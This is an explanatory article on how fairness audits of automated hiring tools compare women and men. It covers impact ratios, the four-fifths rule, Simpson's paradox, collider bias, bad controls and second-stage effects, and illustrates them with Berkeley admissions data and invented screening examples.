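# Fairness audits of automated hiring: which job characteristics should be held constant when comparing women and men?

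## What does a fairness audit of a hiring system compare?

Automated hiring systems are programs that find, score, rank or filter people for jobs, or jobs for people. A fairness audit of such a system measures whether its results differ between groups of candidates, such as women and men, and tries to establish whether the system is at fault. Women and men tend to work in different occupations, for different pay and hours, so their records already differ when they reach the system. An auditor can compare how many get through among all women and all men, among only those who have held similar jobs, or among only those who applied for similar jobs, and these comparisons can give different results.

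### The systems

Employers use these tools partly because they receive so many applications. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) cites an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting and a count of more than 250 AI products for human resources.

Screeners score people who have already applied. The applicant fills in a questionnaire, plays a set of games or records answers on video, and a model uses the result to estimate the applicant's competence or similarity to people the employer already values, such as current staff. With search and ranking tools, the recruiter enters requirements and gets back an ordered list of profiles. Barcelona's municipal employment service uses a commercial search and ranking platform called TalentClue. The service's analysts search by combining keywords with filters, then read the profiles that come back.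 The available filters include sex and age.

Recommenders show vacancies to job seekers. They can show women and men different jobs, though they don't accept or reject anyone. More recently, employers have also been able to give a language model a résumé and a job posting and ask whether to call the applicant back. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of thirteen models 48,048 pairs of résumés, with one male and one female applicant in each pair, and compared how often the models recommended calling back the women and the men.

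These categories overlap. Fabris and colleagues note that software that scores CVs against a job description may help one firm find candidates and another screen them out. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, also describes hiring as a cumulative series of small decisions. An auditor therefore has to name a decision point, the step at which the audit measures the treatment of women and men.

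### Who audits, and with what data

What auditors can see limits what they can hold constant, so access matters more here than it might seem to.

The best-documented audit requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers there may use an automated employment decision tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 of these audits, by eleven auditing firms. Three quarters of the audit reports used historical data, meaning records of real candidates, and 16% used test data. In some of the audits that used test data, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator. The city's rules specify which statistics to calculate but, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out,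 they let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool had been used for, so readers of those audits cannot compare women and men within an occupation.

Researchers sometimes get much more detailed records. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analyzed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from the Barcelona service, from September 2017 to September 2022. The records included sex, age, education, sector, salary band, contract type and how far the candidate got, but not qualifications, skills or work experience, and 24% lacked the candidate's gender. The audit could therefore compare women and men within a salary band, but not those with equal experience. The vendor did not disclose its matching logic to the auditor or the city.

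At the other extreme, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, had no access to models or applicant data. They read the websites of nineteen companies that sell screening assessments and recorded what each one claimed about validity and bias. This method can show what the companies promise, but it cannot produce a comparison of women and men.

Auditors can also invent the applicants. In a correspondence test, they submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests language models that act as agents, presents its synthetic profiles as a screen to run before deployment and distinguishes this from a compliance audit, which computes its figures on a deployer's real applicants. Writing the résumés lets auditors hold everything but the name constant, which they can't do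 with an employer's files because they can control only for what somebody recorded.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

Most of these audits are based on the selection rate, the share of a group's candidates whom the system recommends, shortlists or advances. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group, usually the most selected one. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. When a tool scores candidates instead of passing or failing them, New York's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

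The four-fifths rule comes from the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). In the example, the women's selection rate is exactly four-fifths of the men's. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination. The EEOC has been preparing to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

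The guidelines make exceptions. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger one may not if it rests on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the pool of female candidates unlike the normal pool. This last exception reflects the fact that an impact ratio depends on the candidate pool as well as the tool.

A ratio doesn't show the size of the gap between two rates. Rates of 50% and 40% give a ratio of 0.8, and so do rates of 5% and 4%. For this or other reasons, some researchers prefer to report differences. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports its gaps in percentage points, so its results can't be compared directly with impact ratios.

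An impact ratio can also mislead when the sex of some candidates is unknown. Suppose the example had 20 more candidates whose sex was not recorded, and all of them were women. If none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all 20 advanced, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues computed bounds of this kind for the New York audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked demographic data, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the applicants without data are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the ones with data, the figure fell to 28%.

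In the New York audits as published, every impact ratio below 0.8 came from a breakdown by race or by race and sex together, and none came from a breakdown by sex alone. These are raw ratios, with no job characteristic held constant.

### A diagram of causes

To explain why two selection rates differ, an auditor needs a diagram of what influences what, because this arithmetic does not show it. A small diagram is enough, with five boxes labeled gender, past job, vacancy, score and shortlist. An arrow from one box to another means that the first influences the second.

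Gender has an arrow to past job because women and men end up in different occupations. Gender and past job both have arrows to vacancy. People tend to apply for jobs similar to their past ones, and gender may also influence where they apply or which vacancies a recruiter matches them to. Gender, past job and vacancy all have arrows to score. The system rates a candidate's record against a particular vacancy, and it may also detect gender more directly, from a name on a CV or a voice in a video. Score and vacancy have arrows to shortlist because a high score improves a candidate's chances and some vacancies have more places per candidate than others.

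Past job is a **mediator** of gender's effect on the shortlist, meaning that the supposed cause (gender) influences it and it in turn influences the outcome (the shortlist). Vacancy and score are also mediators. The **total effect** of gender is its effect on the shortlist by all routes through the diagram combined. A **direct effect** is the part that remains when stated mediators are held fixed. Holding past job fixed gives one direct effect, and holding both past job and vacancy fixed gives another, possibly with a different sign. A figure for "the direct effect of gender" therefore has no definite meaning unless the mediators held fixed are listed.

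*Testing discrimination in practice* describes a study in which Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships, in pairs that differed in race or gender. The testers wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. On the textbook's reading, the experimenters were trying to isolate the direct effect of race on the price by holding constant everything else that race affects. But if dealers discriminate partly by reacting to dress and manner, holding these constant leaves some of the discrimination out of the measurement. Holding job histories constant in a hiring audit may leave out some discrimination in the same way.

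A **confounder** influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Vacancy is a confounder if the question is how much the score matters for getting shortlisted. A demanding vacancy may lower scores and also have fewer places, so low scores and rejections would go together to some extent even if recruiters ignored the scores. Researchers routinely and rightly adjust for confounders to remove this kind of distortion. No arrow in the diagram points into gender, however. A person's past job does not influence their gender, so job characteristics are not confounders for the effect of gender, and an auditor who "controls for" them removes part of that effect. There may be good reasons to remove it, but they have to concern what counts as fair, not just good statistical practice.

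The remaining term is **collider**, a variable that two others influence. Score is a collider because arrows from gender and past job both point to it. Conditioning on a collider (comparing only cases that share its value) can create an association that does not exist in the full pool. Suppose women and men have the same spread of experience, and a screener awards one point per year of experience but takes one point off every woman. Among candidates who score five, the men have five years of experience and the women have six. Anyone who compares only candidates with equal scores will wrongly conclude that the women in the pool have more experience. If the employer shortlists strictly by score, women and men with equal scores will also have equal chances, so comparing them will not reveal the penalty.

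### Whose job?

Job characteristics include occupation, pay, hours and contract type. The term could refer to those of any of three jobs.

The job whose characteristics are held constant may be the applicant's own, past or desired, as described by the occupation she held, her last salary or the hours she says she wants. These facts predate anything the system did. It may be the vacancy she applied for, whose terms the employer set and which she presumably chose. Or it may be a job the system picked for her, as when a recommender shows her a part-time post. In that last case, the characteristics are the system's own output. An audit that holds them constant compares only women and men whom the system has already sent to the same kind of job, so it ignores the most obvious way the system could treat women unfairly, which is by sending them to different kinds of jobs than it sends men.

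A variable such as vacancy salary can easily change its role in an audit. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found that the vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, against €17,639 for men. Here salary is the outcome, and the gap of €1,147 is the finding. Women being in lower-paid sectors explains at most part of the gap, because a gap remained in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12 of them.

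The same audit then controls for salary by sorting the vacancies into three bands and comparing shortlisting within each. The women's impact ratio is 1.010 below €15,000, 0.786 between €15,000 and €24,000 (7.43% of women and 9.45% of men shortlisted), and 0.829 above €24,000.

Both analyses are legitimate, but they answer different questions, and the difference matters when interpreting the near-perfect ratio in the lowest band. If the matching process has been steering women toward badly paid vacancies, it could treat women and men equally within that band even though many of those women should have been considered for something better.

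Whether that happened depends partly on who chose the vacancies, and the paper is not quite consistent about this. A chart labels the salary bands as those of the "role applied to", which would mean that salary reflects the candidate's choice. But according to the text, analysts do the matching and candidates do not select their vacancies, so salary would be a result of the process being audited. Galdón-Clavell does not claim to settle the causes, since the data cannot separate the effect of the candidate pool's make-up from that of the platform's filtering or the analysts' discretion.

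An auditor who reports the raw gap may blame the system for differences it did not cause. If a smaller share of the women than of the men in a pool have driven a forklift, a screener that reasonably favors forklift experience for a warehouse job will advance a smaller share of the women, even though the difference in experience existed before the screening. Reporting only the adjusted gap can hide differences the system did cause, because a tool that sends women to lower-paid vacancies can appear fair when the auditor compares women and men at the same level of pay.

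## What happens to a gender gap when job characteristics are held constant?

When an auditor holds a job characteristic constant, the gap between women and men can disappear, grow, or reverse, and a gap can appear where there was none. Invented examples are the easiest way to see how, because they specify exactly how the screener treats each candidate. An auditor rarely knows this about a real screener.

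### A gap that disappears

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer that uses an automated screener. Of the men, 600 work in technical roles and 400 in clerical ones. Of the women, 200 work in technical roles and 800 in clerical ones. The screener shortlists 30% of technical applicants and 10% of clerical applicants, whatever their sex.

It therefore shortlists 220 men (180 technical and 40 clerical), or 22% of the men, and 140 women (60 technical and 80 clerical), or 14% of the women. The women's impact ratio is 14 / 22 = 0.64, well below the four-fifths threshold. But an auditor who compares women and men within each role gets a ratio of exactly 1 in both.

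The whole gap comes from the mix of roles. The shortlisting rate is 30% in one group of roles and 10% in the other, and 80% of the women but only 40% of the men are in the group with the lower rate. Both results are correct. Whether the gap counts against the screener depends on whether a technical background is a good reason to shortlist someone three times as often, which the rates alone can't show. If the employer is hiring engineers, it probably is. If the employer is filling general management posts and the screener has just picked up a preference for technical people from old staff records, an auditor who holds role constant removes the gap the audit should have found.

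### A gap that appears

Now suppose that clerical applicants have the better chances, and that the screener treats women worse than men in both roles.

| Role | Men | Men shortlisted | Women | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 700 | 70 (10%) | 300 | 21 (7%) |
| Clerical | 300 | 120 (40%) | 700 | 210 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 1,000 | 231 (23.1%) |

Overall, the screener shortlists women at a rate about four percentage points higher than men. The men's impact ratio is 0.82, so an auditor who calculates only raw ratios would find none below four-fifths. Within the two roles, the women's impact ratios are 0.70 and 0.75, both below that threshold. Women have the higher overall rate only because most of them are in clerical roles, where the screener shortlists a far larger share of applicants.

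Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and they often use the name also when an overall gap disappears within the strata without reversing. Neither result is logically paradoxical, and both can occur when women and men are distributed differently across the strata and the strata have different selection rates.

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the fall of 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the figures department by department in a 1975 article in *Science*. Of 85 departments, four showed a statistically significant bias against women and six against men. Bickel and his colleagues attributed the overall gap to women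 tending to apply to departments that were hard to get into.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching example drawn from a statistics textbook, lists the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
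| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Just over half of these men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. The pattern is the opposite of the one in the invented example, because here women trail men overall but do about as well or better in most departments. The reversal is incomplete, since women also trail in C and E.

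People usually want one adjusted figure instead of six comparisons, so they have to choose weights. The University of Pennsylvania example weights each department by its total number of applicants, which gives average admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. But an auditor could just as well weight the departments by where the men applied. The rates are then about 44.5% for men and 51.5% for women, because department A gets a lot of weight and the few women who applied there did very well. With weights based on where the women applied, both rates are about 30%. So even with department held constant, women's advantage is about seven points, four points or zero, depending on the weights.

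Bickel and his co-authors concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole and that the gap arose earlier, from the upbringing and education that led women toward crowded fields. The admission figures can't show why women applied where they did. Some departments may have had a reputation for treating women badly, or may have advertised in a way that put them off. Such a department could still admit equal shares of the women and men who applied.

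### A gap that isn't real

The next screener is fair by design. Half of the women and half of the men in the pool are able, meaning they would do the job well. The screener estimates ability from a skills test and does not use gender or past job titles. It shortlists 50% of the able candidates and 10% of the rest, so 30% of each sex are shortlisted.

The candidates' past employers were less fair. They gave senior titles to 80% of able men and 40% of less able men, but to only 60% of able women and 10% of less able women. The figures below are for 1,000 candidates of each sex.

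| Past title | Men | Able men | Men shortlisted | Women | Able women | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 600 | 400 | 220 (37%) | 350 | 300 | 155 (44%) |
| Not senior | 400 | 100 | 80 (20%) | 650 | 200 | 145 (22%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 500 | 300 (30%) |

The screener gives an able woman and an able man exactly the same chance, but an auditor who holds title constant finds women ahead in both rows and may well report that the screener favors them. The gap appears because past employers gave women senior titles less readily, so 86% of the women with senior titles are able, compared with 67% of the men.

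Job title is a collider here because gender and ability both influence it. Gender doesn't predict ability in the pool as a whole, but it does somewhat among holders of senior titles, because the women had to meet a higher standard to get them. Ability also improves a candidate's chance of being shortlisted, so gender becomes associated with shortlisting in this group too. Statisticians call this distortion collider bias, and *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) lists selection bias and Berkson's bias among its other names.

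The same mechanism can hide real discrimination. Suppose the screener shortlists only 41% of able women, but still shortlists 50% of able men and 10% of everyone else. Overall, it now shortlists 25.5% of women and 30% of men. But among candidates with senior titles, it shortlists 36.6% of women and 36.7% of men, and among the other candidates, 19.5% of women and 20% of men. An auditor who holds title constant will therefore find almost no gap, even though the screener penalizes able women.

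An auditor who could also hold ability constant would get the right answer in both versions, because the false gap would disappear and the real penalty would show. But few hiring records contain a reliable measure of ability, and the Barcelona records had no information on skills or work experience.

The statistician William Kruskal raised this problem about Berkeley in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. He argued that comparing women and men within departments can give the wrong answer if something influences both which department people apply to and whether they get in. His example was the applicant's state of residence. Bhadane and colleagues add the example of technical skills specific to a department. If the women who applied to an engineering department were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates there would be a sign of discrimination.

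Bhadane and colleagues then work out what the Berkeley data can show if such a hidden common cause may exist. Their test goes department by department:

1. Find the share of all men who applied to the department and got in, and the same share for women. Keep the larger one.
2. Find the share of all men who applied to the department and failed to get in, and the same share for women. Again keep the larger one.
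3. Add the two figures. If the sum is more than 1 for any department, a hidden cause of this kind cannot explain the data alone, so sex must have influenced admission directly.

Department C has the highest sum of the six largest departments, about 0.32. The paper concludes that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from the data.

This result is correct, but the test could not have found discrimination here. A department's sum can't exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. Those shares are 12% and 32% for department C, and the other departments have lower totals. Even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the result would have been the same. A hidden cause of unlimited strength can explain almost anything, so to reach a conclusion, an auditor has to argue about how strong the hidden cause could plausibly be.

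### The algebra

Two equations cover much of this. Let G be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Let M be a job characteristic, such as past pay or seniority, and Y the outcome, such as the screener's score. Leaving out constants, suppose that

M = aG + u

Y = cG + bM + e

Here a is the average difference in M between women and men, b is how much one more unit of M adds to the outcome, and c is the direct effect of gender with M held fixed. The terms u and e stand for everything else that influences M and Y. We assume neither is correlated with gender.

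Putting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (c + ab)G + (bu + e)

Gender is uncorrelated with the last bracket, so a regression of the outcome on gender alone gives c + ab. This total effect is the sum of the direct effect c and the indirect effect ab through the job characteristic.

In the example where the gap disappeared, M is 1 for a technical role and 0 for a clerical one. Technical roles account for 20% of women and 60% of men, so a = −0.4. A technical role adds 20 percentage points to the chance of selection, so b = 0.2. The screener treats women and men in the same role alike, so c = 0. The total effect is −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08, which is the gap between 22% for men and 14% for women.

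What happens when the auditor adds M to the regression depends on u and e. If they are uncorrelated, the coefficient on gender is c, the direct effect. If they are correlated, part of e can be predicted from u. Write e = ku + r, where k = cov(u,e)/var(u) and r is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with both u and gender. From the first equation, u = M − aG. Substituting both of these gives

Y = cG + bM + k(M − aG) + r = (c − ak)G + (b + k)M + r

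The coefficient on gender is now c − a·cov(u,e)/var(u). The extra term is the collider bias. It is zero if women and men have the same average value of M, or if nothing unmeasured links M to the outcome.

In the example with senior titles, b and c are both zero because the screener ignores title and gender. Women hold fewer senior titles, so a = −0.25. Ability influences both titles and selection, which makes k about 0.19. A regression that controls for title will therefore show a lead of 4.8 percentage points for women that is entirely bias.

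*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same algebra to explain a medical puzzle. In a 1991 study in the United States, babies born to smokers were more likely to have a low birth weight and to die. Among babies with a low birth weight, though, those born to smokers were less likely to die. A plausible explanation is that when a non-smoker's baby is very small, the cause is often another problem that may be more dangerous than smoking. In the book's simplified model, a, b and c are all 1, so smoking has a total effect of 2 on mortality. Adjusting for birth weight changes the coefficient on smoking to 1 − κ/2, where κ is the strength of the other dangers. If κ is 4, the adjusted coefficient is −1 and smoking seems to protect babies.

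To estimate the adjusted coefficient, the auditor also needs some women and men with the same values of M. If every technical applicant were a man and every clerical applicant a woman, the auditor could not compare women and men within either type of job.

### Bad controls in economics

Economists call a variable a bad control if the treatment (the cause under study) affects it. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, give occupation, industry and union membership as classic examples. The usual advice, which they quote from a textbook by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, is to "control only for variables that are not themselves caused by" the treatment. The textbook's example is the effect of a college degree on earnings. Even if colleges handed out places by lottery, a comparison of graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation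 would be hard to interpret, because people who reach a well-paid profession without a degree are probably unusual in other ways.

Taken strictly, this advice would rule out holding any job characteristic constant in a gender audit, since gender can influence all of them. Economists who study pay have never agreed on that. According to Chernozhukov and colleagues, some think only the raw pay gap is a sound guide to discrimination, because education and occupation are partly results of discrimination. Others routinely control for both.

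Within their own model, Chernozhukov and colleagues favor the regression with controls. In the letters used above, c is discrimination in setting wages, and M is a person's education, occupation and other qualifications. The difference a then comes partly from discrimination that kept women out of some kinds of training and work, and partly from differences in what women and men prefer to do. A regression with controls gives c. The raw gap gives c + ab, which mixes both kinds of discrimination with preferences, and the data can't separate the two parts of a. They think most economists would reject the assumption that preferences play no role, so they don't accept the raw gap as a measure of discrimination alone.

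This defense of controls depends on u and e being uncorrelated, and the example with senior titles shows what happens when they are not. The paper itself points out a related weakness. Wage data cover only people with jobs, and whether someone has a job depends partly on the wage they were offered, so every wage regression already conditions on a result of wage offers. One response, which the paper credits to Casey Mulligan and Yona Rubinstein, is to look only at groups in which nearly everyone works, such as highly educated unmarried people. The pay gap remained in that sample.

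Leaving out a bad control can also bias an estimate. Caetano and colleagues study how losing a job affects later earnings. They want to compare workers in similar occupations, because earnings grow at different rates in different occupations. But losing a job also pushes people into lower-ranked occupations, so the occupation they hold afterward is a bad control. Caetano and colleagues instead estimate which occupation these workers would have held if they had kept their jobs, and control for that. Under one set of assumptions, controlling for occupation before the job loss is enough. Their estimates of the earnings loss are roughly 30% smaller than those from either controlling for later occupation or ignoring occupation.

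An auditor can't copy this method directly, because people have a gender before they have an occupation. The method fits better when the auditor is studying the effect of the hiring system, because a candidate's last job came before the system was used on them. The choice of controls therefore depends partly on whether the auditor wants to measure the effect of gender or of the system.

### When the screener never sees gender

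Many employers remove gender from the data their screeners receive. For these systems there is a simple result about holding things constant.

Let X be everything the model receives about a candidate, and let f(X) be its decision. Assume that the model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same decision. All women and men who share an input x then get the same decision, f(x). If f(x) is "shortlist", the selection rate is 100% for both women and men, and otherwise it is 0% for both. The gender gap is therefore zero in every stratum of X that contains both women and men.

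The proof holds for any rule, including one that rejects everyone who attended a women's college. An auditor who holds all the inputs constant will always find a gap of zero for a model of this kind, so full adjustment can't show whether the model treats women fairly. It can only help to check the premise that the auditor has listed all the model's inputs. If a gap remains among candidates who are identical on the listed inputs, the model must be receiving something that is not on the list.

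When all of the system's inputs are held constant, the expected gap is zero even if the system breaks ties at random, as long as the draw ignores gender. An ordinary linear regression that includes every input may still show a small gap, because it only approximates the model's rule and the gender coefficient can pick up some of the error. A full CV usually includes a first name, so for a language model that reads the whole CV, holding all inputs constant would mean comparing women and men who have the same name and the same CV.

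Ferreira (2019), in *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics*, reaches a similar result for human recruiters by imagining a hiring committee that believes every applicant is a man. Among applicants with the same background and qualifications, the chance of being hired then doesn't depend on actual sex. Average hiring rates can still differ because women and men have different backgrounds and qualifications. If nothing important is missing from the records, an analyst can estimate this difference by applying the men's hiring rates to the women's characteristics.

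In the example where women led overall but trailed in both roles, the screener shortlisted 10% of men in technical roles and 40% in clerical ones. If women were shortlisted at the same rates as men in each role, 31% of women would be shortlisted, compared with 19% of men, because most of the women are in clerical roles. The screener actually shortlisted 23.1% of the women, so their lead was four points, eight points smaller than it would have been under equal treatment within roles.

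For a gender-blind model, the result of an audit depends on which of the model's inputs the auditor leaves out of the controls. Suppose a screener uses only a candidate's years of experience and whether the candidate has ever taken a career break of more than a year. It advances everyone who has at least five years of experience and no break. Among candidates with enough experience, 30% of the women and 10% of the men have taken a break. An auditor who holds only experience constant finds that the screener advances 70% of these women and 90% of these men, an impact ratio of 0.78, but finds no gap after also holding career breaks constant.

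More generally, let Z be the inputs that the auditor controls for and W the ones left out. Among candidates who share the value z, the gap is the sum, over every value w, of

f(z,w) × (share of these women with W = w − share of these men with W = w)

where f is 1 if the model advances the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. The gap can differ from zero only if the model uses the inputs in W and women and men with the same z differ in them. Moving an input from W to Z removes its contribution, whether or not the employer had a good reason to use it. In the example, the auditor has to decide whether a career break is an acceptable reason to reject an experienced candidate, and the selection rates can't settle that.

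## Does it matter which decision is being audited?

Over a whole career, gender influences occupation, pay and hours, so an auditor who holds these constant removes part of gender's effect on who gets hired. But an employer that buys a screener may only want to know whether it treats similar applications from women and men the same way. An applicant's past jobs, last salary and choice of vacancy were all fixed before the screener received her application, so they don't mediate its response to her gender. An auditor can therefore hold them constant without removing any of that response.

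This is the main argument for controlling for job characteristics. How far it holds depends on where the audited decision begins.

### The second-stage effect

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) make the argument precise in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. In their main example, a police officer decides whether to arrest someone, and a prosecutor then reads the officer's report and decides whether to bring charges. The officer may have discriminated in making the arrest, and even in writing the report. They argue that a researcher who has data only on arrested people can still measure discrimination by the prosecutor, because the officer forms a perception of the person before the arrest and the prosecutor forms a separate one after it.

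In hiring, the first stage could be everything that leads a person to apply, and the second stage the screener's decision. For each application, let Y(woman) be the decision the screener would make if the applicant appeared to be a woman, and Y(man) the decision it would make on the same application if the applicant appeared to be a man. Each is 1 for "shortlist" and 0 for "reject". The second-stage effect is the average of

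Y(woman) − Y(man)

over all the applicants who reached the screener. A value of −0.05 would mean that appearing to be a woman lowers the chance of being shortlisted by five percentage points.

The auditor sees only one of the two decisions for each applicant and has to estimate the other from similar applicants. This requires two conditions. Gaebler and colleagues call the first one **subset ignorability**. Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the women and the men would have to do equally well on average if the screener perceived them all as women, and likewise if it perceived them all as men. The other condition is **common support**, or overlap, which means that every combination of characteristics in the data includes both women and men. If both conditions hold, the second-stage effect is the sum, over every combination x, of

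(selection rate of women with x − selection rate of men with x) × share of all applicants with x

This is ordinary stratification, with each stratum weighted by its total number of applicants because the effect is an average over everyone who applied. In the University of Pennsylvania example, weighting Berkeley's departments this way gives women a four-point lead. That lead would be the second-stage effect if the women and men who applied to the same department were alike in everything else the committees considered.

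### What the decision-maker saw

Gaebler and colleagues tested the method on simulated arrests in which they knew how much the prosecutor discriminated. They ran 25 versions of the simulation, each with 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people. When they controlled for both criminal history and the officer's report, the estimates were accurate on average, even though the simulated officers discriminated in their arrests and reports. When they left out the report, they underestimated the prosecutor's discrimination in every version, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 1% and 30% of the time. The simulated Black people were less often involved in drug deals than the white people, so their reports tended to be less incriminating, which partly hid the prosecutor's harsher treatment of them.

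The researchers then applied the method to 34,871 real felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the men and 45% of the women. After controls for criminal history, the alleged offense and other details of the case, the gap was 2.5 percentage points. The data lacked some of what the prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence, so the researchers calculated how strongly a missing factor would have to be related to both gender and charging to reverse the result. A factor as strongly related to both as criminal history would not reverse it, but one comparable to the alleged offense might.

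An auditor of software can in principle do better than this, because a vendor can log everything the model receives. If the model receives names, a complete log lets the auditor compare women and men whose applications are otherwise alike. As shown earlier, this comparison always gives a gap of zero for a model that never receives gender. Common support is also a problem when the input is a full CV, since hardly any two are the same.

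Most auditors have less complete records. In Barcelona, for example, a gap within a salary band could come from the analysts' response to gender or from differences in experience that only the analysts could see. The gap therefore isn't a reliable estimate of a second-stage effect.

### One salary, two processes

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse supervisor vacancy pays €28,000 and an assistant vacancy pays €18,000. The 100 women and 100 men looking for work are all equally qualified for both jobs. Each person becomes a candidate for one of the two, and the system shortlists 20% of the female candidates and 20% of the male candidates for each job.

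| Vacancy | Women considered | Women shortlisted | Men considered | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, €28,000 | 40 | 8 | 60 | 12 |
| Assistant, €18,000 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| Both | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

In the first process, the job seekers read both advertisements and choose where to apply, and a screener then scores the applications. The employer set the salary before anyone applied, so an auditor of the screener can hold salary constant and correctly conclude that the screener treats women and men alike. The way the employer advertised the supervisor's job may still be a problem, but the screener had no part in it.

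In the second process, a matching tool reads the 200 profiles, assigns each person to one of the vacancies and draws up the shortlists. The numbers are the same, and holding salary constant again shows no gap. But the tool determined who would compete for the €28,000 job, so each candidate's salary is now one of its results. The raw impact ratio also shows no gap, because the tool shortlists 20 women and 20 men. To find the problem, the auditor has to compare how many women and men are shortlisted for the better-paid job. Eight of the 100 women and 12 of the 100 men are, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67.

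The auditor of the matching tool can still control for facts that predate the matching, such as experience. More generally, what an auditor can treat as given depends on the decision:

| Decision audited | Already fixed | Result of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning people to vacancies | Past jobs, past pay | Vacancy's salary |
| Scoring applications | Past jobs, past pay, vacancy's salary | Score |
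| Shortlisting from the scores | Past jobs, past pay, vacancy's salary, score | Shortlist |
| All three together | Past jobs, past pay | Vacancy's salary, score, shortlist |

Auditors can legitimately control for candidates' scores if they are studying recruiters who receive those scores from an outside vendor, but not if the audit also covers the vendor's tool.

Many real systems fall between the two processes. A recommender ranks vacancies and the job seeker picks from the list, so the salary of the job she applies for depends on both the ranking and her choice. It makes sense to audit the recommender and the screener separately, first comparing the pay of the jobs shown to women and men, then comparing how the screener treats women and men who applied for the same job.

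A system that makes several decisions in a row is also harder to divide into stages. Gaebler and colleagues warn that when one person makes all the decisions, it is often difficult to imagine that person's perception of race changing partway through. The same problem arises when a platform has had a user's gender on file since she signed up.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a court case where this kind of timing mattered. An expert for the US government had analyzed 20,059 traffic-stop forms from a North Carolina sheriff's office to see whether officers treated Latino drivers more harshly after stopping them. The judge objected that the expert had not controlled for factors such as the driver's manner toward the officer. But officers observe a driver's manner only after the stop, when they may already have formed a view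 of the driver's ethnicity, and that view may affect what they observe and record. Similarly, an auditor of interviews who controls for the recruiter's post-interview rating of a candidate's "communication skills" may be controlling for the recruiter's own bias.

### Earlier discrimination

The second-stage effect can be zero even when differences in outcomes are large and unjust. In the earlier example about job titles, women and men were equally able, but past employers had given senior titles to 60% of the men and only 35% of the women. A screener that shortlists 40% of people with senior titles and 10% of everyone else, regardless of gender, would shortlist 28% of those men and 20.5% of those women, an impact ratio of 0.73. The second-stage effect is zero because changing a woman's perceived gender would not change the screener's decision about her. But the screener still passes on past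 employers' discrimination to women who would do the job equally well.

Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their data, prosecutors charged about the same share of Black and white people arrested for possessing drugs. Yet 62% of the people charged were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's population. The researchers note that such prosecutions could be unjustified and discriminatory in their impact even if no prosecutor treated anyone differently because of race.

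They contrast the second-stage effect with a total effect, which also includes discrimination at the first stage. The total effect compares what would happen if both the officer and the prosecutor perceived the person as Black with what would happen if both perceived the person as white. But the researcher chose where this process starts, and that choice leaves out earlier decisions, such as the police department's decision to patrol one neighborhood rather than another. If the researcher starts earlier, the old total effect becomes the second-stage effect of a longer process. Statistics alone can't determine the starting point, because there is no moment at which a person receives a race or gender and everything else follows.

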